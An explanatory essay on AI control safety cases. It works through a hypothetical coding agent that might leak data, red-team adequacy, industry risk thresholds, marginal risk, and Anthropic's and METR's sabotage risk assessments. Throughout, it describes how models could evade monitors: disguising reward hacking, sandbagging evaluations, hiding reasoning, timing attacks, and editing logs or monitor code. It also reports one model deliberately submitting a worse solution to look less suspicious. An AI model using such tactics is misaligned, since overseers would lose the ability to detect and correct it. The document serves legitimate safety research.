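To show that it has identified the ways data could leak, the company can produce a map of every system the agent can reach, a record of how its analysts derived the 20 scenarios from the map, and a review by people who worked on neither. The defeater is a route that nobody listed. Balesni and colleagues point out that there is no agreed procedure for making such an analysis complete. Removing permissions may help more than further brainstorming, since an agent that cannot open internet connections has fewer ways to leak data. Lee and colleagues treat such a restriction as a separate claim, which the developer has to support by inspecting the mechanism or trying to break it.

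The red team's ability is harder to establish. The company can document who was on the team, how much time they had, and how they did against safeguards with known flaws. Balesni and colleagues also give reasons why a red team may currently have an advantage over the model. It can learn from failed attempts, while a deployed model that fails will probably get caught. It may know the company's security procedures and have search tools that the model lacks, and it can get help from weaker AI systems that the company trusts. An agent could still be better at attacking than the red team, and the company will probably have to accept this defeater as a residual doubt and cover it with a safety margin. A business that buys its model from someone else is in a worse position. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case for the underlying model would help such businesses, but frontier developers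 do not currently provide one.

To show that the test resembles deployment, the company can compare the tasks, tools, permissions, data, and human reviewers' workload in each. One defeater is that the reviewers knew a test was under way and read every flagged action with unusual care. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard record for such doubts. Here it would include who raised the doubt and why, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, the company's response, the remaining risk, and what should trigger another review. The company might repeat part of the test without warning the reviewers, and reopen the question if their workload rises. Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep rejected challenges, because auditors can learn as much from them as from accepted ones.

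A second defeater is the limited variety of scenarios. The red team made 300 attempts across 20 scenarios, or about 15 per scenario. Another 300 attempts at the same scenarios would give more evidence about those 20 situations, but might never reveal a weakness that appears only in some other kind of work.

The direct evidence for a low failure rate is the test result, together with the scoring rules and enough of the logs for someone else to rescore the attempts. The company should work out what rate it needs before it runs the test, because afterwards it could choose a rate it has already met. Under the strict setting, the main defeater is luck, since a monitor that misses an occasional attack could still stop 300 in a row.

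An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Evidence that someone will act could come from timed drills, records of who has the authority to stop the agent, and data on how long flags wait for review at the busiest hours. Timing is especially important for leaks because a company cannot take back leaked data the way it can delete a bad line of code. A monitor that reads the agent's actions an hour late could detect every leak without preventing any of them. The red team should therefore score an attempt as successful if the data got out, even if the monitor flagged it.

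Barrett and colleagues ran into similar difficulties when they tried their method on a fictional case, in which a robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They raise three timing problems for the claim that the company could take the agent down: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities while the claim is in force, and code already in shipped products.

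The last of the six claims is that the safeguards stay as they were when tested. The company can support it with locked settings, a log of every change, and new simulated attacks during the 90 days. The most likely defeaters are mundane. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers become less vigilant after long periods without incidents. A manager tired of false alarms may switch from the strict setting to the lenient one. Coverage, the share of the agent's real activity to which the monitor applies, can also fall. If 2% of tasks start using a new tool that the monitor does not cover, up to 18,000 tasks will go unmonitored over the 90 days.

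Barrett and colleagues add that an attack on the assurance infrastructure itself can be a path to harm. For example, a coding agent that can edit the monitor's code or the logs can both weaken a safeguard and remove the evidence that it did so. Developers seem to neglect this part of the argument, since at most 10% of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed link the safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

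### Agreeing on which tests to run

The company's 20 scenarios are weak evidence if the people who designed the safeguards also picked the attacks. In the procedure Balesni and colleagues describe, the red team picks the attacks, the blue team can object, and a judge rules.

The judge's rulings become part of the safety case, and any ruling that makes the test easier for the blue team adds an assumption to it. Suppose the red team plans an attack that assumes the agent has read the monitor's source code, and the blue team objects that the agent cannot open the place where the code is stored. If the judge agrees and excludes the attack, the safety case depends on the claim that the agent cannot get the code, and someone has to supply evidence for that claim.

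In Balesni and colleagues' worked example, the agent can tamper with training data in about half of its attempts without safeguards. The red team defeats the blue team's first two designs. Against the third, the automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and the human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks it flags, so about 1.5% get through. Half of these fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves about 0.75%. The rules did not let the red team train its attacks against one part of the monitoring, because full access to the model's internals would probably have made the test unwinnable for the blue team. Separate tests had to establish that this part was reliable.

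All these figures are hypothetical. The judge accepts 0.75% for this threat, but Balesni and colleagues do not say by what standard. The company with the coding agent is in a better position here because it fixed its acceptance level first.

The 0.75% is also the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while the claim covers a year. The risk over a year can be close to 0.75% only because the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attack. About 98.5% of attempts end that way, so the agent rarely gets a second try and its chance of ever succeeding stays at about 0.75%. If the reviewers only blocked each attack and let the agent continue, it would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.9925^100). The argument therefore depends on the claim that alarms lead to effective action much more than that claim's place near the end of the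 list suggests.

The blue team's motives matter too. It may patch only the attacks it has seen, and the safeguards would then pass the next round without being much stronger against new ones. Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting how much the blue team learns about successful attacks, and tying some of its pay to the number and severity of incidents in the years after deployment. They consider good incentives for both teams an unsolved problem.

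### What Anthropic's sketches leave open

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and commit sabotage. The developer has to support three claims: that it can prevent sabotage inside its organisation well enough to keep the overall risk very low, that the model cannot hide its abilities or motives during tests, and that the model will not undermine the procedures that use it, such as monitoring.

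The first sketch relies on detecting signs of harmful plans in the model's internal workings, and the second is a control argument. The third concerns whether a stage of training rewards deception, and covers only models that the developer uses for monitoring and evaluation. Anthropic concludes that none of the three fully addresses the risk of sabotage, although it expects a real safety case to combine them.

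The control sketch is much like the coding agent's case. The developer restricts the model to approved uses, has a trusted model monitor its output, and trains an attacker to test the monitor. The developer would then conclude that even a hostile model could not have more than an X% chance of doing serious damage unless the monitor had more than a Y% chance of flagging its output. Anthropic leaves X and Y blank and sets no acceptable level of risk, because these depend on evidence that did not yet exist. The sketch therefore gives the form of the argument without establishing that any model would pass.

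Several of the gaps Anthropic lists directly affect the six claims. It regards getting the model to produce its strongest possible attacks as an especially hard elicitation problem. Simulated situations varied and realistic enough to pass for real ones are very difficult to produce, and it is unclear even how to test whether the model can tell the difference. More generally, Anthropic doubts that anyone can derive rigorous guarantees about a model just from observing its outputs.

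A developer also has to decide when the safeguards have passed. In the sketches, the blue team wins every round. Anthropic asks what a developer should conclude if the red team wins one round and the blue team then improves its procedures and wins the rest. The worked example of Balesni and colleagues is such a case, since its third design passes after two failures. Repeated rounds may fit the safeguards to the attacks in the test. If the company with the coding agent repaired its monitor after a failed test, it would need scenarios the blue team had not seen, because the blue team might have passed the old 20 only by learning them.

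Anthropic also acknowledges drawbacks. Restricting the model to approved uses may reduce revenue and rule out very beneficial deployments. A developer might also have to delay a launch because its monitor is not accurate enough or its simulations are not convincing, even with essentially no concrete evidence that the model is a threat.

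## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The company with the coding agent set its acceptable level of risk, a 0.1% chance of a leak over 90 days, before it ran any tests, so it could not adjust the level to suit the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours setting limits in advance for this reason, but warns that a fixed limit gives the company a new motive to produce a risk estimate low enough to pass.

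### Ceilings on probability and on expected harm

The 0.1% is a ceiling on the probability of a stated harm. It treats a leak of one customer's address the same as a leak of the whole customer database. The company could set a ceiling on expected harm instead. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. To calculate expected harm, the company would multiply the damage from each possible leak by its probability and add up the results. A ceiling of $20,000 per 90 days would permit a 10% chance of a leak that costs $200,000, or a 0.02% chance of one that costs $100 million.

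Many people would find the second possibility worse, and some regulators agree. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people. If it considered only expected deaths, it would require an accident that kills 1,000 people to be 100 times less likely. Instead, it requires such an accident to be 10,000 times less likely, at 1 in a billion a year.

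Expected harm also stops being useful when the possible harm has no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would make the risk infinite, and no deployment could pass. A limit on the probability of catastrophe still works, but someone has to choose that limit.

If the developer assesses each harm separately, it also needs to divide the ceiling on total risk among them. The US space industry used to apply a limit of 0.00003 to each of three launch hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 0.0001 for all three, roughly the sum of the earlier limits. *CENTRY* proposes a risk budget that limits how much risk each component of an AI system can contribute. If the company with the coding agent wants to keep the total risk of leaks, deletion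 and sabotage below 0.1%, it could allow about 0.03% for each.

### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* collects official limits from several industries. The Dutch figure in the last row follows from the regulator's formula.

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No second limit given | Federal Aviation Administration, 1988 |
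| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year | Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2020 |
| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year | Health and Safety Commission |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year | Federal Office for the Environment |
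| Dutch nuclear plants | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year | No second limit given | Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, 2020 |

The British limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss one, although the two cover different activities. Regulators agree more closely about how much risk to any one person is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Maritime Organization all use 1 in a million per year. Their agreement supports that figure less than it appears to, because most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries. Some considered the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Few apart from the maritime regulators seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically.

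AI developers can likewise state the harm, the probability and the unit together, and set stricter limits for larger accidents. The numbers are harder to transfer because aviation has good accident statistics, while AI has had few incidents. American nuclear limits also concern people within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant, but an AI model can cause harm anywhere in the world.

A hostile model would also choose when to act, so operating hours measure exposure less well for such a model than flight-hours do for aircraft. A worn aircraft part fails whether or not anyone is watching, but a model that works against its safeguards might behave perfectly for 10,000 hours and act in the one hour when the monitor is down.

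### The period and the unit

The same risk can sound very different when stated in a different unit. The coding agent's ceiling of 0.1% over 90 days looks lax beside aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. But the company expects 900,000 tasks in those 90 days, so the ceiling is about 1 in 900 million per task. Quoting that figure could make the deployment sound as safe as a flight. Conversely, an airline that flew a million hours a year at the aviation limit would have about a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that prevents a safe landing.

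If the agent stays in use for a year, or about four 90-day periods, at the same level of risk, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^(365/90), or about 0.4%. If the company runs ten such deployments for a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.999^(10 × 365/90), or about 4%. A board that would accept a 0.1% risk might refuse a 4% risk, but it could end up with 4% by approving ten safety cases that each meet the 0.1% limit and renewing them every 90 days.

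The 4% figure is based on the assumption that the deployments fail independently. If they all use the same monitor, one weakness could cause several leaks at once. The chance of at least one leak would then be below 4%, but the company would probably lose more if leaks did happen.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a 12-month period might suit AI because it matches the business year. It adds that someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, so the harm would fall outside that period. The coding agent's claim avoids this problem by counting delayed leaks.

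### As low as reasonably practicable

A developer that stays under its risk ceiling may still be able to reduce the risk cheaply. The principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires an operator to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Many industries combine ALARP with two risk limits. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and the operator need do nothing more if the risk is below the lower one. The operator has to apply ALARP when the risk is between the two.

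Suppose the coding agent has a 0.02% chance of causing a $100 million leak over 90 days. A safeguard that halves this chance would prevent an expected $10,000 of damage. The company would probably have to buy the safeguard if it cost $15,000, but not if it cost $1 million. The principle sets no exact cutoff between those prices, so whoever is responsible for the risk has to decide whether to accept what remains or spend more. Critics call the principle vague, and some also say that it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation.

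Feakins and colleagues propose the principle as a way around the problem of infinite severity. This is doubtful, because if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it less likely, and no cost would be grossly disproportionate to that benefit. The principle therefore needs a finite value for the harm. It also needs the upper limit, since a developer with a dangerous model could otherwise claim to have done enough once it had no affordable safeguards left to add.

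### What "very low" means

Some safety claims describe risk in words rather than numbers, such as the "very low" overall risk of sabotage in Anthropic's 2024 sketches. Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it did not yet have the information to set a target. It also gave no probabilities for the steps of the argument, since future research could make developers much more confident in some steps than others.

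A sketch can leave "very low" undefined, but in a real safety case nobody could check such a rating against a test result. One manager at the company with the coding agent might take it to mean 1% and another 1 in 100,000, and both could approve the same document without noticing that they disagree. The risk could also grow without the rating changing.

The company can prevent this by defining its terms before the test, for instance by stating that "very low" means below 0.1% over the whole deployment. The rating is then a name for a numerical ceiling. Purely verbal limits appear to be very uncommon in regulation, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, although AI developers' own frameworks use phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

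### Proposals for frontier AI

Developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out its likelihood, which depends on circumstances outside the model. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because they aren't tied to a particular accident. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that companies often set their own risk tolerances, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds.

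Several proposals would tie decisions more closely to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each framework state the maximum risk the company will accept and include a safety margin in its thresholds. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. The example safety case from Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This is ten times stricter than the level Britain accepts for the transport of dangerous substances, but 100 times looser than the level the Swiss office considers unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broader, qualitative objectives and later ones to become more quantitative.

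*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the fullest case for numerical limits. These limits concern the harm itself, which is what the public cares about. They also let a developer compare different dangers in the same unit. Without them, a developer might unknowingly set its capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion at very different levels of risk. A regulator that sets a limit can also let companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

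The main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Catastrophes are rare, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know what their AI models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants a low number can take advantage of this uncertainty, and the number will still look scientific. One remedy is to split the estimate into steps and give each to a different assessor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that numerical limits should for now inform decisions without determining them, and that regulators should ideally set them, because the public bears much of the harm.

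The estimation problem matters more when the limit is lower. The company with the coding agent can compare its 0.1% figure with test results and its own history of leaks, but it could not check a figure of 1 in 10 million this way.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The limits described so far apply mainly to absolute risk, the total risk from an activity. Marginal risk is the difference between that total and some baseline. European transport regulation considers marginal risk when it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Safety cases for self-driving cars often compare the car with a human driver.

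Comparing the agent's risk with that of the arrangement it would replace is often fair and usually easier. Suppose the coding agent would replace contractors who have a 0.3% chance of leaking data in any 90-day period. An agent with a 0.1% chance would make the company safer, but a ceiling of 0.05% would rule it out and leave the riskier contractors in place. The company should still state the difference in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

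*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates marginal risk by first working out how likely a harm would be without AI, but notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Control arguments often concern these scenarios, and for them a developer could only compare its model with other AI models.

Several companies' frameworks let them consider competitors' models when deciding how much risk to accept. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI's framework said that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI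 would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another, and they take time and money that the rival does not spend.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such a rule reliably. Companies already find it hard to measure their own models' capabilities and safeguards, and they know much less about their competitors'. The reasoning behind the rule also works better for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. An attacker may need only one weakly protected model, so a second may add little risk. But if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the second nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

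A broader objection is that every developer can justify its own risk by pointing to the others. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems. The discussion below it includes an example with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of doing harm. If that harm is a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2%. Without any one of them it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The excuse is weaker when the total risk is low. If the chance were 1% each, the total would be about 3%, and each developer would add almost its full 1%.

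One participant in the discussion replies that people who work on advanced AI do not rely on this excuse, because they believe their work improves the odds of a good future. That may be true of some of them, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. According to Williams and colleagues, courts in some jurisdictions have faced a similar problem with asbestos, and they hold each negligent mine liable for a worker's illness even if the worker would have fallen ill without that mine.

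Risk can also rise gradually when each new model becomes the baseline for the next. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason. A fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would avoid this compounding, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

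Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. According to GovAI, Anthropic has promised since its 2026 policy rewrite to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective than its own and cost about the same.

A rival's weak monitor gives the company with the coding agent no reason to accept a higher risk, because the company's own data is no less likely to leak. A developer whose model could contribute to a global catastrophe has more reason to consider what other developers are doing. But if it reports only the risk its own model adds, the people approving the deployment cannot see how large the total risk has become.

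## Checking that the red team was strong enough

The company with the coding agent can compare its test results with its acceptance level only if it knows how good its red team was. Under the strict monitor setting, all 300 of the team's attempts to leak data failed. Good safeguards would produce this result, but so would a red team that was inexperienced, badly informed or short of time. Every control argument therefore depends on the elicitation assumption that the red team's attacks were at least as good as the best ones the deployed model could make.

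### What the red team had to work with

A reviewer needs to know what the red team could see. A team that has read the monitor's instructions and sees its verdict on every attempt is a much harder test than a team that only learns whether the data got out. The reviewer also needs to know how many people were on the team, how many hours and how much computing power they had, and whether any of them had defeated similar safeguards before. If a model wrote the attacks, it matters whether the team only prompted it or also trained it for the job.

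These details can greatly change a result. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of part of the monitor that Anthropic uses during training to detect reward hacking (cheating on a task to collect the reward). Anthropic took examples of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked the model to disguise them. With one try per example, the model never got the detection rate below the level at which Anthropic would treat the problem as severe. With up to 50 tries per example, and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it did so for about 40% of the examples.

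If Anthropic had stopped after the one-try version, it could have reported that the monitor passed every time. Anthropic considers the 50-try version unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models against this monitor and the models get no chance to learn from the monitor's reactions. That is a fair point, but a safety case would have to support these claims about the model's circumstances separately. The 50-try version also added both extra tries and a view of the monitor's reasoning, so the test does not show which helped more.

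### Whether the red team had run out of ideas

The timing of the successes can show whether the red team was still improving when it stopped. Under the lenient setting, 3 of the company's 300 attempts succeeded. If all three came in the first 100, the team may have used up its good ideas. If they came at attempts 150, 240 and 290, another week might have produced several more. Three successes are too few to be sure in either case.

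Under the strict setting there were no successes, so the company has to look at near misses. Suppose the monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50. If the red team's best attempts scored 90, 75, 62 and 55 in successive weeks, the team was close to succeeding when time ran out. The lack of successes is more convincing if the best score stayed near 85 throughout.

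A team can also stop improving because it is stuck, and a second team that works independently can reveal this. Suppose each team lists the weaknesses it finds in an early version of the safeguards. The first team finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it was equally likely to find any weakness, it has found about half of all the weaknesses, so there are about 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about 4 that neither has found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many of the animals they marked turn up in a second catch.

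The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones. Two teams that share a background or rely on the same AI model will have very similar lists and may wrongly conclude that little remains to find.

The company can also plant weaknesses in the safeguards without telling the red team. If the team finds eight out of ten, it is probably good at finding weaknesses of that kind. If it finds only three, its failure to find real ones is little evidence that there are none. The company can only plant kinds of weakness it has thought of, so a high score is weaker evidence that the team would find unfamiliar ones.

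Anthropic has tested its auditors this way. These auditors look for bad aims in models rather than holes in safeguards, but the principle is the same. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes several exercises with models that the company had deliberately made to misbehave. In one, an automated auditor identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly held back on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill. In another, a person working with an automated auditor picked out all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. It worked hard to make the misbehaviour difficult to find in only one of the exercises, and all of the models were weaker than Opus 4.6. The results are therefore much better evidence about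 poorly hidden problems than about well hidden ones.

### From the red team to the deployed model

Even a red team that has done its best may be better or worse at attacking than the deployed model. For now, the red team has the advantage of being able to learn from failed attempts, and Anthropic's argument in April relied heavily on the deployed model not having that chance. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the sabotage scenarios require if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore argued mainly that the model could not do these things covertly and without practice.

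This advantage may not last. A more capable model might succeed the first time, or learn how the monitor behaves from documents it reads during its work. It may also get better at choosing when to attack. The coding agent will have 900,000 tasks to choose from, whereas the red team had 20 scenarios. Human red teamers also improve more slowly than AI models, so a team that was better than last year's agent may be worse than this year's. The measured failure rate would then be too low, and the results would not show the error.

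The company could add an AI model to the red team, ideally one at least as capable as the agent. The strength of the test would then depend on how well the company could elicit that model's ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, raised this problem with Anthropic's February report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR objects that the evidence about the ability of the model in Anthropic's report to hide what it is doing did not come from strong elicitation, such as further training on the task. For firm conclusions about hidden reasoning, METR wants testers to elicit the model's ability about as strongly as its original training did, or to test it with its written reasoning switched off.

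The simplest way to strengthen a red-team model is to train it directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning. In April, Anthropic gave a reason for not doing this, which was that the model would become unrealistically good at keeping secrets. That is a good reason not to treat the result as an estimate of what the deployed model would do, but a weaker reason not to run the test. If the safeguards hold against an overtrained attacker, they will probably hold against the deployed model. If they fail, the company has learned little about the deployed model and needs a more realistic test.

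The same reasoning lets the company build a safety margin into the test. It can give the red team information that the agent will lack, such as the monitor's instructions, or run the test with one safeguard switched off. If the red team still fails, the agent could succeed only if it were more skilled than the team by more than enough to make up for lacking these advantages. The company has to show that the agent does lack them, because otherwise there is no margin.

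The company can also apply a margin to the result. Suppose it repeats the test with attackers built on three successive generations of a model and measures failure rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.9%. If the agent is one generation ahead of the strongest attacker, the company should plan for about 2.7%. This assumes that ability grows steadily, which is doubtful. Anthropic found that capabilities increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between its earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its experience with older models.

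### Sandbagging

A model with hidden aims has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities, because its developer may restrict or retrain it if it does well. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is unable to cause harm.

Sandbagging also affects a control evaluation if the untrusted model helps to write the attacks. Suppose the model could have succeeded in 30 of 300 attempts but spoiled 27 of those 30 on purpose. The company would measure an attack success rate of 1% when the true rate was 10%. A control argument is supposed to hold even if the model is hostile, but here the company would be trusting the model to attack as well as it can.

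A red team can reduce this problem by also using people and unrelated models. Training the attacking model on the task should help too, because the model earns less reward when it holds back. Scores may also be low because a well-behaved model refuses to attack or doesn't try hard. Anthropic checked for this in April with a version of Mythos Preview that it had trained to refuse fewer harmful requests. That version was slightly worse than the normal one at hiding its actions, so refusals probably did not cause the low scores. The check cannot rule out that the model held back for some other reason.

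### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic supports its risk reports with tests of covert action, which measure whether a model can take a forbidden action without a monitor noticing. A model that does badly on these tests is less likely to get past the safeguards in use or hide bad aims from auditors. Anthropic (2025) used three such tests in a pilot report on an earlier model, and warned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation. METR (2025) added that the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, although it thought this unlikely.

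The main test in February 2026 was SHADE-Arena, in which the model gets an ordinary task and an instruction to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and the monitor could read that reasoning, and 16% when it could not. Anthropic concluded that it would almost certainly catch a model with this level of ability and a real hidden goal.

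That conclusion is reasonable if the model has to act many times to do serious harm. If every failure exposed the model, its chance of five successes in a row would be about 1 in 5,300 (0.18^5). The conclusion is much less reasonable for harms that need only one success. The company with the coding agent could not accept an 18% chance of a leak, even if it caught the agent the other 82% of the time. It would probably catch the agent less often than that, because some failures in such a test happen when the model does not finish the side task.

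Anthropic does not consider this strong evidence. It adjusted the model's instructions but did not train the model for the task, and it had no human scores for comparison or clearly defined threshold for concern. Human scores would have been especially useful for judging a red team, since they would have shown whether people or the model were better at the same covert tasks. Another model graded the transcripts, and Anthropic read only a handful of them. A separate test measured whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. The model did badly, but Anthropic thought the elicitation was too weak for the result to have much value.

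METR expected that more training could raise the 18%. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had unnoticed errors. METR's own preliminary results suggested that the older Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently without written reasoning. METR thought this weakened the evidence, but it still agreed that Opus 4.6 was too limited to easily carry out ambitious harmful plans under Anthropic's safeguards. It was uncertain about the separate claim that the model was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's audits. The model had misbehaved in ways that suggested the audits might have missed other problems, and METR expected models to recognise artificial tests. It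 nevertheless agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk.

METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not manage long projects on its own. That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thinks the follow-up may have put pressure on them, and doubts that a small survey would reliably catch new capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, still concludes that the model's ability to deceive is too limited to invalidate the evidence.

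In April, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests on Mythos Preview:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Complete a side task unnoticed during ordinary work | About 3.8% success in runs with long written reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test closer to Anthropic's own work | Complete a side task unnoticed | Slightly above or below Claude Opus, depending on the setting |
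| Selective action | Attempt only the side tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed | About 35% success on the single SHADE-Arena task it attempted; a lower success rate than usual on Minimal-LinuxBench |
| Rare action | Take a harmless action at a stated low rate | Worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6; in more realistic settings every model's rate fell to zero |
| Secret password | Keep a password from an AI investigator over a long conversation | No recent model managed it reliably; Opus 4.6 did best |

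The 3.8% covers only runs with long written reasoning, so it is not comparable with February's 18%. The monitor has the most to read in those runs, and earlier models had almost never succeeded in them. A company that based its safety margin on a multiple of the earlier models' rate would have expected zero.

For a control argument, a model's ability to choose when to attack matters more than its average success rate, because a hostile agent would wait for a good opportunity. The 35% comes from a single task, and Anthropic thinks it may be a coincidence or may arise because opportunities are easier to judge in SHADE-Arena. The result on Minimal-LinuxBench supports this caution. But if a later model could reliably pick the tasks on which it would succeed, its average score would be a poor measure of the danger.

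Anthropic lists several other limits. None of the tests matches the actions in its sabotage scenarios, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server. The secret is part of the model's instructions, so the model may give it away more easily than it would a goal of its own. Anthropic tried, with little success, to find instructions that would raise the SHADE-Arena score, but it did not train the model for the task. It also discovered that in about 8% of training episodes, the code that calculated rewards could see the model's written reasoning. This may have taught the model to control what it writes, which would make its reasoning less useful to a monitor.

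Anthropic also ran a test that is less exposed to sandbagging, because the model has no obvious reason to do badly on it. The company replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. METR had objected to the same test in February, arguing that maths may not be where hidden reasoning helps most. A model deciding whether to cheat, for example, has more reason to hide its thinking.

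Anthropic could not rule out that Mythos Preview was sandbagging on the covert tests. It thought this unlikely, partly because SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench scores had changed plausibly from one model to the next, and it doubted that Mythos Preview could fake a score that fit the trend. However, Mythos Preview did worse than the less capable Opus 4.6 on the password and rare-action tests, which surprised Anthropic. In a separate test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious.

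The argument against sandbagging is also partly circular. Anthropic doubts that the model could underperform so carefully without revealing some of its planning in its written reasoning, but the tests are meant to measure how well the model can hide its plans. The maths result provides some independent support. Anthropic called the evidence that the model could not reliably complete complex covert tasks "moderately strong". It had only moderate confidence that its monitoring would detect the actions most of its sabotage scenarios require.

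According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report again claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) says the report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses heavily for coding and other work. The evidence for the claim is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of this evidence because it comes from tests, and a model with strong covert abilities might recognise that it is being tested.

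Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. A reviewer should therefore not treat those claims as independent reasons for confidence. For example, Anthropic might argue that its audits would have revealed bad aims and that its monitors would catch bad actions. Both arguments could be wrong if the model is better at hiding them than it appeared in tests.

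## Checking that the test resembles the deployment

A strong red team can still produce a misleading result if the system it attacks differs from the one people use. The company with the coding agent tested 20 scenarios and wants to draw a conclusion about 900,000 tasks. That inference depends on the realism assumption, which is that the test matches the deployment in every respect that affects whether an attack succeeds.

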